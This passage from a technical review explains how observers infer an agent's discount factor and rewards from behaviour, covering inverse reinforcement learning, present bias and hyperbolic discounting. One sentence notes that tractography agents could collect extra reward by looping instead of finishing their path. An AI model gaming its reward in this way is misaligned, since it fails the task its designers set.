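The paper therefore gives a weaker condition for predicting behaviour in a third environment. The observer checks whether watching an agent there would narrow down the rewards further. If it would not, every reward function that fits the first two agents leads to the right policy there. Otherwise, at least one leads to a wrong policy.

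Two of the experiments tested predictions of this kind. In one, simulated agents moved around a grid while the wind pushed them one square at each step. Observing four agents under different wind patterns was not enough to recover the rewards, because agents can't control the wind. Yet a policy computed from the inferred rewards was optimal under a new wind pattern. In the other, a simulated firm chose how much to invest while its productivity varied at random. Observations at two levels of variability were enough to predict its policy at a third, much higher level. The observer knew each agent's γ and exact policy in these tests, so they provide little evidence about how well such predictions would work with limited data.

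### When two environments are barely different

Limited data can matter more than the rank test suggests. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with states 0 and 1 and actions 0 and 1. The agents have a discount factor γ of 0.9 and earn a reward of 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 0.

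| Environment | Chance that the next state is 0 |
|---|---|
| First | 0.75, whatever the agent does |
| Second | 0.25, or slightly more after action 0 in state 0 |
| New | 1 after action 0 in state 1, otherwise 0 |

In the first environment the agent can't influence anything, so an observer can't tell from its behaviour which state it prefers. In the second it has a tiny influence, and its preference causes an equally tiny departure from random choice. An observer with a finite number of observations could easily miss this and infer exactly the wrong rewards, −1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Under these rewards, the agent's behaviour is optimal in the first environment and nearly optimal in the second. The two environments pass the rank test however small the difference between them is, so passing it doesn't rule out this mistake.

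In the new environment, the mistake nearly halves the value the agent obtains. An agent in state 1 can stay there with action 1 or leave with action 0, and from state 0 it always returns to state 1. A perfect optimiser with the true rewards would stay, which is worth 10 from state 1. One with the inferred rewards would leave whenever it could and earn the reward only every other step, which is worth about 5.3.

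Although the agents in this example make no mistakes about their true rewards, an observer with limited data has to accept any reward function under which their behaviour is close to optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank test with a measure of how much the environments differ. They prove that inferred rewards will work nearly as well as the true ones in any new environment if the two observed environments differ enough and the agents' behaviour is close enough to optimal under the inferred rewards. With a single agent, they can guarantee this only for small changes in the transition probabilities.

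### Estimating rewards and γ together

All the methods that compare environments assume that the observer knows γ. An observer who doesn't can try to estimate it together with the rewards, usually by guessing both, calculating how often an agent with those preferences would take each action, and adjusting the guess until the predicted frequencies match the observed ones as closely as possible. The observer normally also assumes that the rewards follow a formula with only a few unknown numbers, because otherwise many combinations of γ and rewards would fit equally well.

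That formula can determine the answer. For the manager who replaces 10, 20 and 50 per cent of engines, suppose the reward for keeping an engine falls as its mileage rises.

| Assumption about the reward for keeping | Implied γ |
|---|---|
| Falls by the same amount from low to medium as from medium to high | None |
| Falls twice as much from medium to high as from low to medium | 0.13 |
| Falls four times as much from medium to high as from low to medium | 0.51 |
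| Falls only from medium to high | 0.885 |

The last three assumptions all reproduce the manager's behaviour exactly. According to Abbring and Daljord, Tatiana Komarova and colleagues proved in 2018 that a formula for the rewards can be enough to determine γ. But Andriy Norets and Xun Tang showed that if the observer doesn't know the distribution of the private shocks, the same data may allow a range of values of γ. If the distribution could be almost any continuous one, every γ is possible.

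Another idea is to observe several agents who share the same rewards but differ in patience. According to Rawat and Rust, Yao and colleagues (2024) showed that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both the rewards and the discount factors. Whether this works depends on the number of experts and the assumptions about rewards. Suppose one person's log odds of waiting for a prize are 3 and another's are 0. Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.6 explain this if the prize is worth 10 and the immediate reward 6. Discount factors of 0.8 and 0.5 explain it equally well if the immediate reward is 5 instead.

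Watching the two people in a richer environment wouldn't reveal their discount factors. The two equations for the firms with the repairable machine have a solution for any two different discount factors, with different rewards for each pair. The same is true of any two agents in one environment if the observer places no restrictions on the rewards. Observing a third agent with a different γ can determine all three discount factors, as long as the environment has at least four states and the actions affect them in sufficiently varied ways.

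Rawat and Rust warn in their August 2026 review that predictions about new environments depend on assumptions that are hard to verify. Such predictions can still be accurate. Rawat and Rust cite Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006) and Peter Lee and colleagues (2026), who estimated models from the control groups of field experiments and correctly predicted how the treatment groups would respond.

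Lee and colleagues studied people reading serialised fiction, who decide after each episode whether to go on. To separate the pleasure of the current episode from the anticipation of later ones, they assumed that a reader who stops gets nothing now and nothing later. The success of a model like this supports the whole model, including its rewards and its account of what people expect. It is weaker evidence about the discount factor γ itself, because an error in the rewards can offset an error in γ. Changing only the delay would test γ more directly.

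## Does the discount factor belong to the agent or to its situation?

Even a test that changes only the delay may not measure how much an agent minds waiting. An agent may prefer an early reward because the later one might never arrive, or because an engineer gave it a low discount factor to make it learn faster. A discount factor that reflects a preference stays the same in a new environment, as does one set by an engineer, unless the engineer changes it. But if it reflects the risk that the later reward never arrives, it changes with that risk.

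### Impatience as a trait

*The theory of interest* (1930), by the economist Irving Fisher, defines impatience as the percentage by which a person prefers a guaranteed dollar now to a guaranteed dollar in a year. Someone who would need at least $1.10 in a year to give up a dollar now has an impatience of 10 per cent, or a yearly discount factor (γ) of about 0.91. Both dollars are guaranteed, so the definition leaves out the risk of not getting the money.

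In the summary chapter *Interest and Purchasing Power of Money* (Econlib's text), Fisher argues that a person's impatience depends on their character and on the size, timing and riskiness of their expected income. Fisher says poverty makes people more impatient, partly because they have to survive the present to have any future. A rising income does too, because money is scarcer now than it will be later. Fisher's example of risk is unmarried sailors and soldiers, who spend freely because they may not live long. Fisher concludes that there are "many rates of time preference, or impatience, according to the risks involved".

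An observer can easily mistake an agent's circumstances for a preference. Suppose a person has a yearly discount factor of 0.95 but expects a pay rise, after which an extra dollar will matter half as much to them. A dollar next year is then worth 47.5 cents today. An observer who treats dollars as rewards will infer a discount factor of 0.475, and will predict far too much impatience once the person's pay has levelled off.

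Borrowing can hide impatience. If a bank lends at 5 per cent, even a very impatient person should choose $110 next year over $100 today, because they can borrow almost $105 against it and spend that now. Their choice then depends more on the bank's interest rate than on their impatience.

### Koopmans's axioms

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, derived impatience from more basic assumptions about how an agent values plans for an infinite future. Two of them, which HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* writes out formally, matter most here:

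- **Stationarity:** if two plans have the same first step, the agent's ranking of them stays the same when that step is removed and everything else happens one step sooner.
- **Non-complementarity:** the agent's ranking of possible first steps doesn't depend on what follows, and its ranking of what follows doesn't depend on the first step.

Koopmans also assumed that small changes to a plan change its value only slightly, that what the agent consumes makes some difference, and that there is a best plan and a worst one. These assumptions imply impatience for broad classes of plans. A stronger form of non-complementarity, in which the trade-off between any two steps doesn't depend on the other steps, leads to a discounted sum with a single γ.

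The axioms do not show that γ will stay the same in another environment. An agent that always faces the same chance of dying before the next step can satisfy them all, yet its γ will rise if the danger goes away.

### A chance that the process ends

Suppose an agent has a pure γ of 0.99, meaning that each step of delay reduces the value it places on a guaranteed reward by 1 per cent. At every step there is also a 10 per cent chance that the process ends and the agent gets nothing more. A reward k steps away is then worth 0.99ᵏ × 0.9ᵏ, or 0.891ᵏ, of its full value, so the agent behaves as if its γ were 0.891.

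If the agent can have 5 now or 10 in ten steps, it takes the 5, because the 10 is worth only 3.15. An observer who applied the 0.891 discount factor in a safe environment would predict the same choice, but the agent would wait, because without the danger the 10 is worth about 9.0. The agent chooses to wait whenever the chance of ending is below about 5.8 per cent per step.

We can infer only the product of an agent's pure discount factor γ and its chance of surviving each step from behaviour under one level of danger, so a much less patient agent in a much safer place can behave identically.

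| Pure γ | Chance of ending per step | Worth of 10 in ten steps | Worth once the danger is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10% | 3.15 | 9.04 |
| 0.90 | 1% | 3.15 | 3.49 |

Both agents take the 5 at first, but only the one with a pure γ of 0.99 waits once the danger is gone.

An observer who knows the danger can correct for it by dividing 0.891 by 0.9. Equivalently, the observer can add a terminal state to the MDP and give every action a 10 per cent chance of leading there. Algorithm 1 then returns a range for the pure γ. This works only if the agent knows the danger too. If the danger goes away but the agent still expects a 10 per cent chance of ending, it will keep taking the 5.

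### A factor that a designer chose

A computer program's γ may be a setting that someone adjusted until training went well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), programs learned to adjust a search algorithm as it ran. A larger γ helped them plan further ahead but made their learning less stable.

*What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* (2023) describes programs that learn to trace nerve fibres in brain scans. A search over possible settings mostly selected discount factors between 0.5 and 0.85, although 0.9 to 0.99 is standard in the field. This may be because a program can collect extra reward by looping inside the brain's white matter instead of finishing its path, and a low discount factor discourages looping by giving less weight to later rewards.

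*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) uses two discount factors. One is part of the environment, and the learning program has to use it. The other is a tool for designing the rewards. A computer searches for the lowest value at which the rewards still lead to the behaviour the designer wants, because rewards that work at a low value tend to be quicker to learn from.

The prediction rule works for such a program if the program learns a new policy in each environment with the same γ, as Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues' simulated agent did. The rule can fail if the designer chooses a new γ for each task, or if the program stops learning. Suppose a program with a γ of 0.9 learned to take the long route at the fork because that route is worth 9, and someone then raises the reward for the short route to 20. Retraining would make the program switch. If it has stopped learning and can perceive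 only its location, it will keep taking the long route.

### Discounts that vary with state and action

Danger may also differ from place to place. On a dangerous road, the agent with a pure γ of 0.99 would take a reward of 5 now over 10 in ten steps, but in a safe house it would wait. If the observer ignores the danger, the choice on the road implies that γ is at most 0.933, and the choice in the house implies that it is at least 0.933. Adding the danger to the transition probabilities makes both choices consistent with a γ of 0.99.

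In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) asks whether a rational agent needs a single γ. The paper's seven axioms concern prospects, each made up of a starting state and a policy to follow from there.

1. **Asymmetry:** an agent that prefers A to B does not also prefer B to A.
2. **Negative transitivity:** an agent that does not prefer A to B, or B to C, does not prefer A to C.
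3. **Independence:** an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a gamble that might give A to the same gamble with B in A's place.
4. **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other one is worse.
5. **Irrelevance of unrealizable actions:** two policies are equally good if they differ only in situations that can't arise.
6. **Dynamic consistency:** the agent ranks its plans for what to do after an action in the same way before and after taking it.
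7. **Horizon continuity:** the longer an agent follows one policy before switching to another, the closer the result comes in value to never switching.

The first four are standard axioms of decision theory. An agent that satisfies them ranks prospects by the expected value of some number U. With the other axioms, Pitis shows that taking action a in state s and then following policy Π is worth

U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × the expected value of U(s′, Π)

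where s′ is the next state. Γ(s, a) takes the place of γ, and can be different for every state and action.

The agent has one scale for valuing its later plans before it takes action a and another for afterwards. Dynamic consistency requires both scales to rank all plans and gambles alike, so they can differ only in their zero point and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. R(s, a) is the shift in the zero point and Γ(s, a) is the change of unit. The axioms don't require the change of unit to be the same for every action.

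Pitis illustrates this with an agent that walks forever along a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path. It can jump down one path per step but cannot climb back up.

| Plan | Worth to the agent |
|---|---|
| Stay on the high path forever | 50 |
| Stay on the middle path forever | 0 |
| Stay on the low path forever | 100 |
| Start on the middle path and jump down at once | 80 |
| Start on the middle path and jump down after one step | 70 |
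| Start on the high path and jump down twice at once | 70 |
| Start on the high path and jump down twice after one step | 60 |

These values satisfy all seven axioms, but no fixed γ can produce them in an MDP with one state per path. With a fixed γ, waiting one step on the middle path must earn 70 − 80γ, since the agent then has a plan worth 80. Waiting one step on the high path must earn 60 − 70γ. The middle path's reward is larger by 10(1 − γ), so staying there forever would be worth 10 more than staying on the high path, but the agent values staying on the high path 50 more. One set of discounts that fits has a Γ of 0.5 for staying on the high path, 0.875 for staying on the middle path and 0.9 for everything else.

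An observer might never notice the difference between the two models. Pitis proves that for any fixed γ below 1, some reward function gives the agent's best policy exactly the value the agent assigns it. On the cliff, both models correctly predict that the agent will jump down as soon as it can. But if fences prevent jumping and the agent must choose between the high path and the middle one, the fixed-γ model predicts the middle path, while the agent chooses the high one.

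Γ can be greater than 1, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. If staying on the high path has a Γ of 1.2 but the agent slips to the middle path half the time, trying to stay has a finite value of 182.5, because the agent is certain to slip eventually. Earlier theorists ruled out discounts above 1 by requiring every endless sequence of actions to have a finite value. Pitis replies that an agent need not value sequences that can't happen, just as a chess program need not evaluate a game in which the same opening move repeats forever.

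Pitis's argument is about what a rational agent may do, and is not evidence that real agents discount this way. If they do, prediction becomes much harder, because an observer who watches an agent in one set of states can't infer its Γ in others without knowing why Γ varies. If Γ varies with danger, the observer can work out Γ in a new state from the danger there.

### The length of a step

Γ can also vary because actions take different amounts of time. If an agent's γ is 0.9 per day, it values a reward after a one-day job at 0.9 times the same reward received immediately, and a reward after a five-day job at 0.59 times. An MDP that counts each job as one step therefore needs a different discount for each.

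If all steps in an environment have the same length, a single conversion is enough, and the new γ is the old γ raised to the power of the new step length divided by the old step length. A γ of 0.9 per day becomes 0.9^(1/24), or about 0.9956, per hour. Likewise, a 10 per cent daily chance of ending becomes about 0.44 per cent per hour.

| γ used | Steps in the new environment | Reward | Predicted worth now | Actual worth now |
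|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, copied from daily steps | Hours | 100 tomorrow | 8 | 90 |
| 0.9956, copied from hourly steps | Days | 100 in 30 days | 88 | 4 |

Copying the daily figure to hourly steps would lead the observer to predict, wrongly, that the agent would take 50 now rather than wait for 100 tomorrow. Rounding also matters when steps are short, because 0.9956 rounds to 1.00 at two decimal places, which means no discounting. Pitis points out that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 makes a steady, endless income worth over 10 per cent more.

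Converting γ to match a new step length can be a mistake if the agent is a program. Suppose an engineer makes a robot act ten times a second instead of once, and retrains it with the same γ of 0.99 per step. The robot now discounts ten times as fast in clock time, and an observer who converts γ to 0.999 will expect it to be more patient than it is.

### Is the true discount factor the best one to use?

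An observer who infers an agent's rewards from a few observations may predict its choices better with a discount factor lower than the agent's own. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an observer who knows the transition probabilities and has seen what an expert does in some states. The observer picks a discount factor γ̂ and finds rewards that explain those actions. The observer then predicts that the expert will follow the best policy for these rewards and γ̂ in the other states.

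With a high γ̂, distant rewards can explain an action, so many patterns of rewards may fit a few observations. The observer may overfit by choosing a pattern that fits those observations by accident and is wrong elsewhere. A low γ̂ leaves fewer plausible explanations, but the observer may miss distant rewards that the expert is pursuing.

Xu and colleagues express this trade-off as a limit on how much value the predicted policy loses compared with the expert's, judged by the expert's own rewards and discount factor γ₀. With high probability, the loss is at most

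2R_max/(1 − γ̂)² × √(L/2N) + R_max(γ₀ − γ̂)/[(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)]

R_max is the largest possible reward and N is the number of observations. L is a logarithm that grows with the number of states and the number of policies that could be optimal at γ̂. The first term is the error from limited data, and it rises steeply with γ̂. The second is the error from looking less far ahead than the expert, and it is zero when γ̂ = γ₀.

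Suppose R_max is 1, γ₀ is 0.99 and L stays constant. The table starts with enough observations to make √(L/2N) equal to 0.01.

| Observations | Limit on the loss with γ̂ = 0.99 | γ̂ with the lowest limit | Limit on the loss with that γ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 200 | 0.96 | 87.5 |
| 4N | 100 | 0.98 | 75 |
| 16N | 50 | 0.99 | 50 |

No policy can lose more than 100 here, so a limit of 200 rules nothing out. The limits are loose even with a lot of data. In a grid with 100 states and nine actions, the first row could require about a million observations.

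The theory has other weaknesses. The theorem requires an estimation error that shrinks as the number of observations increases, but the appendix derives one that grows. Xu and colleagues also argue that a higher γ̂ allows more policies to be optimal. This need not be true if the observer can choose any rewards, because the same policies can then be optimal at every γ̂ between 0 and 1. A low γ̂ helps only if the observer has a reason to reject extreme rewards. For the bus manager, giving up 0.4 to service an engine makes sense at γ̂ = 0.9 if a low-mileage engine next period is worth at least 0.89 more than a high-mileage one. At γ̂ = 0.1, the difference would have to be at least 8, which an observer might find implausible.

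The experiments are stronger evidence. Xu and colleagues used four kinds of grid, with ten random examples of each. The expert had nine actions and a 10 per cent chance of moving at random.

| Task | Size | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 10 × 10 | 1 at each of four goals |
| Gridworld-hard | 15 × 15 | 1 at each of six goals |
| Objectworld-linear | 10 × 10 | 3 or 1 at an object, depending on its colour |
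| Objectworld-nonlinear | 10 × 10 | 1, 0 or −1, depending on the distance to objects of each colour |

An error was a state in which the predicted action differed from the expert's. The expert's γ was 0.99 with one method of inferring rewards, while with another the expert planned 20 steps ahead without discounting. In all four tasks, and with every amount of data, the observer made the fewest errors with a γ̂ below 0.99 or a horizon shorter than 20 steps. When data were limited, errors generally fell as γ̂ rose to a certain point, then increased sharply.

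The observer can find a good γ̂ without knowing the expert's rewards. Xu and colleagues tried 20 random values below 0.99, inferred rewards for each from 80 per cent of the observations, and kept the value that best predicted the remaining 20 per cent. This worked almost as well as choosing γ̂ by reference to the expert's action in every state, and better than setting it to 0.99.

The best γ̂ was high when the observer had very little data, fell sharply as data increased, and then gradually rose again. The formula explains only the later rise. Xu and colleagues suggest that a high γ̂ helps when observations are very few because it lets the observer generalise from the states it has seen to neighbouring ones.

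These results are about how to learn from limited data rather than what the expert values, since the best γ̂ changed with the number of observations while the expert's γ stayed at 0.99. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses different symbols for the true discount factor and the one used in learning, which it mostly sets to 1.

Xu and colleagues also did not test predictions in a changed environment. Their observer used the inferred rewards and γ̂ together to predict actions in unseen states of the same grid. An observer who treated γ̂ alone as the expert's discount factor could mispredict the expert's choices elsewhere. If the best γ̂ were 0.9, for example, the observer would predict that the expert takes a reward of 5 now over a reward of 10 in ten steps, but the expert, whose true γ is 0.99, would wait.

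## What if no single discount factor describes the agent?

A person may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Both offers pay $10 more for one extra day of waiting, so an agent with a constant discount factor γ would treat them alike. Hyperbolic discounting allows the two choices to differ. Under this rule, a reward of x that arrives after t steps is worth

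x/(1 + kt)

now, where k is a positive number that is larger for a more impatient agent. At k = 1, a reward loses half its worth over the first step of delay, a third of the remainder over the second, and only a tenth of the remainder over the ninth. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) cite extensive behavioural research suggesting that this rule describes people better than a constant γ does.

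Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use the dollar example with k = 1.

| When the $100 arrives | Worth of the $100 now | Worth of $110 a day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 55 | $100 |
| In 30 days | 3.23 | 3.44 | $110 |

This is a preference reversal. The agent prefers the $110 when the $100 is more than nine days away, and prefers the $100 when it is closer than that. A constant γ can explain both choices only if it is exactly 10/11, which would make the agent indifferent each time.

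A preference reversal does not prove hyperbolic discounting, because the rewards may have changed. In an example from Richard Thaler, people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) points out that rewards that vary over time could also explain these choices. For instance, someone who is hungry today could make both choices with a constant γ.

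### Present bias

Economists often use a simpler rule, called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The agent discounts by a constant γ at each step, and also multiplies every reward that isn't immediate by a present-bias factor β between 0 and 1:

r₀ + βγr₁ + βγ²r₂ + βγ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the long-run discount factor, which economists usually write as δ in this model. If β is 1, there is no present bias and the rule is ordinary exponential discounting.

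With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.99, $110 tomorrow is worth about $87 today, so the agent takes $100 today. If the $100 is at least a day away, β applies to both amounts and cancels out, so the agent prefers the $110. This agent switches to the $100 only when it becomes available, not nine days before.

### Agents that foresee their reversals and agents that do not

An agent whose preferences reverse may make a plan and later abandon it. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent with k = 1 that can join a gym, which costs 1. At the next step it can exercise, which costs 16, and a step after that it enjoys a benefit of 30. It can also go home at either of the first two steps, for a reward of 0. Before joining, the whole plan is worth

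−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so joining and exercising beats going home. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better. What the agent does depends on how it deals with this conflict.

| Type of agent | How it chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Keeps to the plan that was best at the start | Joins and exercises |
| Naive | Makes a new best plan at each step, and expects to keep to it | Joins, then goes home |
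| Sophisticated | Picks the best action given what it will really do later | Never joins |

Skalse and Abate prove that the three types behave identically if γ is constant. They also restate an older result that constant discounting is the only kind that never leads to reversals. If an agent's discounting isn't constant, an observer therefore has to know its type as well as its discounting to predict its choices. Suppose the gym offers a contract that forces members to exercise. The sophisticated agent would pay up to 1 extra for it, because it makes the plan worth having, while the naive agent would pay nothing extra, because it expects to exercise anyway.

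### The fitted discount factor depends on the delay

To an agent with k = 1, a reward one step away is worth half its size, so an observer who assumes a constant γ will infer that γ is 0.5. The observer will then predict that a reward nine steps away is worth 0.5⁹, or 0.2 per cent of its size, but the agent values it at 10 per cent. The table shows the results of measuring the agent at other delays.

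| Delay observed | Fitted γ | Predicted worth after 1 step (really 50%) | After 9 steps (really 10%) | After 30 steps (really 3.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.50 | 50% | 0.2% | Almost 0 |
| 3 steps | 0.63 | 63% | 1.6% | Almost 0 |
| 9 steps | 0.77 | 77% | 10% | 0.05% |
| 30 steps | 0.89 | 89% | 36% | 3.2% |

Each fitted γ overstates the agent's impatience at delays longer than the one observed and understates it at shorter ones. Predictions are much better for delays close to the observed one. For example, the γ fitted at nine steps implies that a reward ten steps away is worth 7.7 per cent of its size, and the true figure is 9.1 per cent.

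The timing of the earlier reward has to be similar too. The γ of 0.5 comes from comparing a reward now with one at the next step. It predicts that the agent will prefer 100 in nine steps to 150 in ten, but this agent prefers the 150, because it values the 150 at 13.6 and the 100 at 10.

Endless rewards cause a worse problem. At the fork, the long route gives 1 at every later step. An agent with k = 10 values this at 1/11 + 1/21 + 1/31 and so on, a sum that grows without limit, so the agent takes the long route despite being very impatient. An observer who assumed a constant γ would infer a value of at least 0.5 and predict that the agent will wait for 10 at the next step instead of taking 4 now. But the 10 is worth only 0.91 to this agent, so it takes the 4. To avoid infinite values, Skalse and Abate mostly consider environments guaranteed to end within a fixed number of steps.

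### What behaviour reveals about the rewards

If the observer doesn't know the rewards either, potential shaping again causes a problem, in a modified form. Suppose the rewards at the gym differ from those in the original example.

| Action | Original reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go home without joining | 0 | 0 |
| Join | −1 | 14 |
| Go home after joining | 0 | −30 |
| Exercise | −16 | −46 |
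| Enjoy the benefit | 30 | 30 |

The alternative lowers both rewards available after joining by 30 and raises the reward for joining by 15. At k = 1, a loss of 30 at the next step counts as a loss of 15 now, so the changes cancel. Naive and sophisticated agents each behave the same way under both sets of rewards, even if they sometimes make mistakes.

Suppose an adviser infers the rewards from this behaviour and wants to recommend the best plan for someone with a constant γ of 0.9. Joining and exercising is worth 8.9 under the original rewards, so the adviser would recommend it, but it is worth −3.1 under the alternative rewards, so the adviser would recommend staying away. The adviser can't tell from the observed behaviour which recommendation is right.

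Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general, using a version of Boltzmann rationality for each type of agent. For naive and sophisticated agents, an observer who knows the complete policy can determine the rewards except for changes of the kind shown in the table. These changes have no simple formula, but the observer can calculate them by working backwards from the final step. They leave the exact ambiguity for resolute agents open, because a resolute agent's choice can depend on how much time has passed as well as on its state.

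Skalse and Abate also show that in almost any environment that is certain to end, the inferred rewards are not enough to find the best policy under a constant γ unless γ equals the agent's own discount over the first step. This is because every reward function has a counterpart that leads to the same behaviour but has different optimal policies. At k = 1, the result does not apply to a planner with γ = 0.5, but that planner discounts the second step by half, while the agent discounts it by only a third. They show that in some environments this later mismatch is enough to make the inferred rewards inadequate.

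Like the theorems about constant discounting, these are worst-case results. They apply when someone reuses the rewards with different discounting, as an adviser might to correct for the agent's impatience.

### Inferring temptation from a route

Evans and colleagues tried to infer an agent's rewards, discounting and type together. Their agents walk through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. One agent sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another avoids the shop by taking a longer route to the cafe.

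The program starts by assigning equal probabilities, within fixed limits, to many possible agents. These agents differ in how much they value each restaurant, in k, in how often they make mistakes, and in whether they are naive, are sophisticated, or don't discount at all. The program then raises the probability of agents that would be likely to take the observed route. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, which allows the program to represent temptation.

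When the route ends at the doughnut shop, the program infers that the agent is either very careless or naive, because an agent that preferred doughnuts would have gone to another branch nearer the start. If the agent is naive, it must value the cafe more than the doughnuts, but not by so much that it could resist them. For the agent that makes the detour, the program can't determine k separately from the value of the cafe. A strong preference for the cafe fits the detour only if k is also high, since otherwise the agent could have walked past the doughnuts without giving in.

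Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people saw evidence that the agent usually preferred the cafe and then rated several explanations for each route. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. In another experiment, 71 people without such evidence wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the program also gave those explanations more weight.

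In the last experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose doughnuts twice and the cafe once. Fifty-four per cent judged that it preferred the cafe, and a program that allowed for time inconsistency gave this a probability of 59 per cent. A program that ignored time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. The two inferences could lead to opposite predictions about what the agent would choose if it had to order lunch a day ahead, when the temptation would be weaker.

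The evidence for the method is limited. With a margin of error of 7 points, 54 per cent is hard to distinguish from an even split. Agreement with human judges shows only that the program's inferences resemble people's, which may be wrong. Nobody could check the program's inferences against what the agents did next, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

### Estimating present bias separately

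Economists have tried to estimate β and γ from ordinary choices. *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Fang and Wang, 2009), an early attempt, used women's decisions to have mammograms and reported preliminary evidence of both present bias and naivety. The paper also offered a proof that such data could identify these parameters, but Abbring and Daljord later showed that the proof was incorrect.

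Abbring and colleagues worked out what an observer can learn about sophisticated agents by assuming that certain rewards are equal, as in the bus example. With two such assumptions instead of one, usually only a finite number of pairs of β and γ fit the choice frequencies. In practice, the pairs are hard to tell apart. An agent with one period left after the current one discounts the next step's rewards by βγ, so the observer can infer only that product from its choices. To separate the two factors, the observer also needs choices from an earlier period, and even those depend on β and γ mostly through their product.

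In a simulation with a million agents, β was 0.8 and γ was 0.5. The estimates from 100 simulated datasets were spread along the curve βγ = 0.4, so the product was fairly accurate but the separate values were not. When Abbring and colleagues fitted a single discount factor to such data, they got 0.40. With this factor, a reward one step away has the right value, but a reward three steps away is worth 6.4 per cent of its size, while the agent values it at 10 per cent.

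*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) instead uses changes in behaviour over time, much as Liu and Lin do for a constant γ. If the environment has J states, the observer needs at least 3J − 1 periods and some pairs of equal rewards. The agent must also be sophisticated, because a naive agent's plans depend on mistaken beliefs about its future choices, and the observer never sees those beliefs.

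In simulations with five states, 16 periods and 10,000 agents, Tsubota's estimates of β and γ were close to the true values of 0.85 and 0.90 on average, but their standard errors were 0.20 and 0.15, compared with about 0.01 or less for the rewards. An observer with one dataset like this could easily mistake a patient agent with strong present bias for an impatient one with none.

Liu and Lin tested whether the extra parameter is worth estimating. They adapted Tsubota's method to their own simulated environment, where the long-run γ was 0.8, and compared it with a method that assumes a constant γ. Each dataset contained a million histories.

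| Method | Typical error in γ if the agent has no present bias | Typical error in γ if β is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant γ | 0.056 | 0.083 |
| β and γ together | 0.088 | 0.109 |

The constant-γ method had the smaller typical error even when its assumption was false. Estimating β reduced the average bias in γ from 0.049 to 0.034, but it also made the estimates vary more between datasets, and the added variation outweighed the reduction in bias. This might change with more data. Liu and Lin measured errors in γ, not in predicted choices, and even a good estimate of γ, without β, would mispredict choices that involve an immediate reward.

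Their constant-γ estimates were close on average to the long-run factor of 0.8, not to the product βγ of 0.56. In the simulation by Abbring and colleagues, the single factor matched the product. So what a fitted γ measures can depend on the environment and the method, even for agents that all follow the same two-parameter rule.

Fitting a model with present bias can also suggest that an agent is present-biased when it isn't. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, studied people who must finish a task, such as paying a parking fine, before a deadline. A person may leave it until late because of present bias, but a patient person may also wait in case tomorrow is more convenient. In one example, a person with no present bias and a sophisticated person with a β of 0.8 face different costs of paying, yet their chances of paying on any given day never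 differ by more than half a percentage point.

Heidhues and Strack prove that an observer can infer nothing from completion times alone about β, γ or whether the person is sophisticated or fully naive without restricting how the costs and benefits vary. In one example, the agent had no present bias (β = 1), and the observer knew γ and the mean and spread of the payoffs. Assuming the wrong shape for the payoff distribution still gave estimates of β from 0.56 to 0.82. The lowest estimate came from assuming an extreme value distribution, the standard choice for private shocks in dynamic discrete choice models.

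### When the second parameter is worth having

An observer who knows the rewards and can choose what to offer can separate β and γ more easily. The choice depends only on γ if both rewards are in the future, because β cancels out, but on both β and γ if one reward is immediate. Suppose an agent takes 100 now over 150 at the next step, but prefers 150 in six steps to 100 in five. The first choice shows that βγ is at most 2/3, and the second that γ is at least 2/3.

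| New offer | Agent waits if | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in three steps or 160 in four | γ exceeds 0.63 | Waits |
| 100 now or 140 at the next step | βγ exceeds 0.71 | Takes the 100 |
| 100 now or 300 in three steps | βγ³ exceeds 0.33 | None |

An observer who assumed a constant γ would conclude that it was exactly 2/3 and predict that the agent would turn down the 300. But the agent might be present-biased, with a β of 0.7 and a γ of 0.95, in which case it would wait for the 300. Allowing for β rightly makes the observer less certain about this offer. For the other two offers, a constant γ gives the same predictions with less effort.

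Abbring and colleagues recommend building studies around reversals of this kind, or around people's willingness to limit their own future options. Such studies must define "immediate" carefully. *How Soon Is Now?* (Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela, 2017) estimated a β of 0.90 to 0.92 from experiments on choices between payments, but found present bias only when participants received same-day payments straight after the session. A β estimated from payments made on the spot may therefore not apply to a payment due that evening.

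### A discount that depends on history

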